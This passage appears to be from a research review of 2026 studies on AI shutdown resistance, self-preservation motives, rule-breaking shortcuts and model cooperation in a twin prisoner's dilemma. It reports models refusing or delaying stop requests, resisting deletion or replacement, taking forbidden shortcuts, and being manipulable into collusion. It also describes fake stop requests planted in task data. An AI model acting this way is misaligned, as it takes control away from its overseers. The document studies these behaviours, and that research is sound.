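These changes all concern a task set in the prompt. To test for an objective acquired in training, developers could train two copies of a system, one that loses reward when someone stops it and one that receives the same average reward either way. If only the first copy resists being stopped, the lost reward explains the resistance. This resembles the method in "Discovering Agents", which cuts a variable off from its effects and checks whether the agent still responds to it. Thornley's theorem applies whether the agent values staying on as an end in itself or for the sake of the task, so the distinction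 matters mainly for choosing a remedy.

### Stop requests in the middle of real work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by inserting stop requests into recordings of work in progress. It used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: the software task sets SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and SWE-chat, which records developers' conversations with coding assistants. Seven models each received six kinds of request at ten points per task or session, giving 63,000 trials. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine.

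The models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The table shows how often each model failed to comply on Terminal-Bench, with the signature check and in a smaller run without it. The last column shows how many of 32 false requests made the model stop when it had no signature check. These requests were hidden in data the model read during its task.

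| Model | With check | Without check | False requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the requests it could not check and none of those it could check. Its earlier refusals therefore seem to come more from caution about who was asking than from an incentive to stay on. However, the version with the check also gave the models explicit instructions for stopping, so the check may not account for the whole difference.

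On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about the sender does not explain all of them. The most common stated reason there was that the task came first (26%), followed by suspicion of the request (21%). In all three collections, failures to comply were least common when the request said the task had been cancelled. This would be expected if models put the task first, since finishing a cancelled task achieves nothing. However, the six requests also differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a test that changed only the task's value would provide.

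A system may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average estimate was at least 0.95 for the two sets of software tasks but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. The study doesn't test whether a system would try to prevent a request from being sent, or how it would behave if training had given it a goal of its own.

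### Changing one pressure at a time

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier studies of self-preservation and concludes that they cannot yet distinguish an instrumental motive from simpler behaviour triggered by the scenarios. Two other 2026 studies address this by changing one feature of a situation at a time.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models by having simulated users ask them to make decisions about themselves, such as accepting shutdown or handing work to a replacement. In 26% of 6,944 episodes, the model hesitated, objected, delayed or did more to avoid the outcome the user needed. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The measure is broad enough to include handing the decision back to the human. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61%, but did this in 43% of those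 cases. The study counts this as delay because the human had delegated the decision, but it would count as deferring in the off-switch game.

Two of the changes resemble the pause and the handover in the imaginary example:

- When the model faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, episodes in which it cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3%. Those in which it cited the task stayed at 12%.
- When the work was less likely to fail without the model, episodes in which it cited the task fell to about 6%. Those in which it cited its own fate did not change.

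Both motives therefore seem to exist, and a remedy for one may not work for the other. The evidence relies partly on the agents' stated reasons, which may not be the real ones, but Zhang and colleagues also compared matched scenarios. A coding agent asked to delete itself and its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when that memory held the only copy of a clinic's notes. Resistance to a cost cut was at least as common when the cut threatened an ordinary tool (64%) as when it threatened the agent itself (51%). Without this comparison, researchers might have mistaken the 51% for evidence of a desire to survive.

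*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven workplace tasks, each with an approved method and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. The models took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. When the shortcut was allowed but no longer helped with the task, they took it 7.6 percentage points less often than when it was allowed and useful. When the shortcut was forbidden but the approved method was blocked, the rate rose from 1.9% to 17.6%. Telling the models that the task was critical, or that their own existence was at stake, made almost no difference. These results support drawing a causal path from the shortcut through the task to the utility. They give no sign of a separate path through survival, though only some of the shortcuts involved resisting shutdown.

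### Do similar models cooperate?

In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that treats its choice as evidence about its twin cooperates, while one that treats it as an intervention defects. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on a one-round prisoner's dilemma, telling each model how similar it was to the other player on a scale from 0% to 100%.

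When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity (70% of the time) and never at 100%. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout. Each figure comes from only ten samples.

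The models' written reasoning suggests that most of them cooperated out of self-interest. They rarely mentioned the total payoff to both players. Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. The score above which cooperation has the higher expected payoff then depends on what they expect the other player to do otherwise. In the earlier one-round example, the other player otherwise does the opposite, and the threshold is 75%. If the other player otherwise defects whatever the model chooses, the threshold is 50%. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, as causal decision theory recommends.

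A model that treated its choice as evidence would ignore a score that carried no information. Kundu and colleagues tested this by telling the models that the similarity score came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised these scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the meaningless scores as well. Three models also cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

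These models seem to respond partly to the word "similarity" itself, where they should rely on evidence. A causal diagram of such a model needs an arrow from the reported score to the model's decision, whether or not the score reflects a real connection between the players. Someone could therefore use a made-up score to induce cooperation, or collusion between AI systems.
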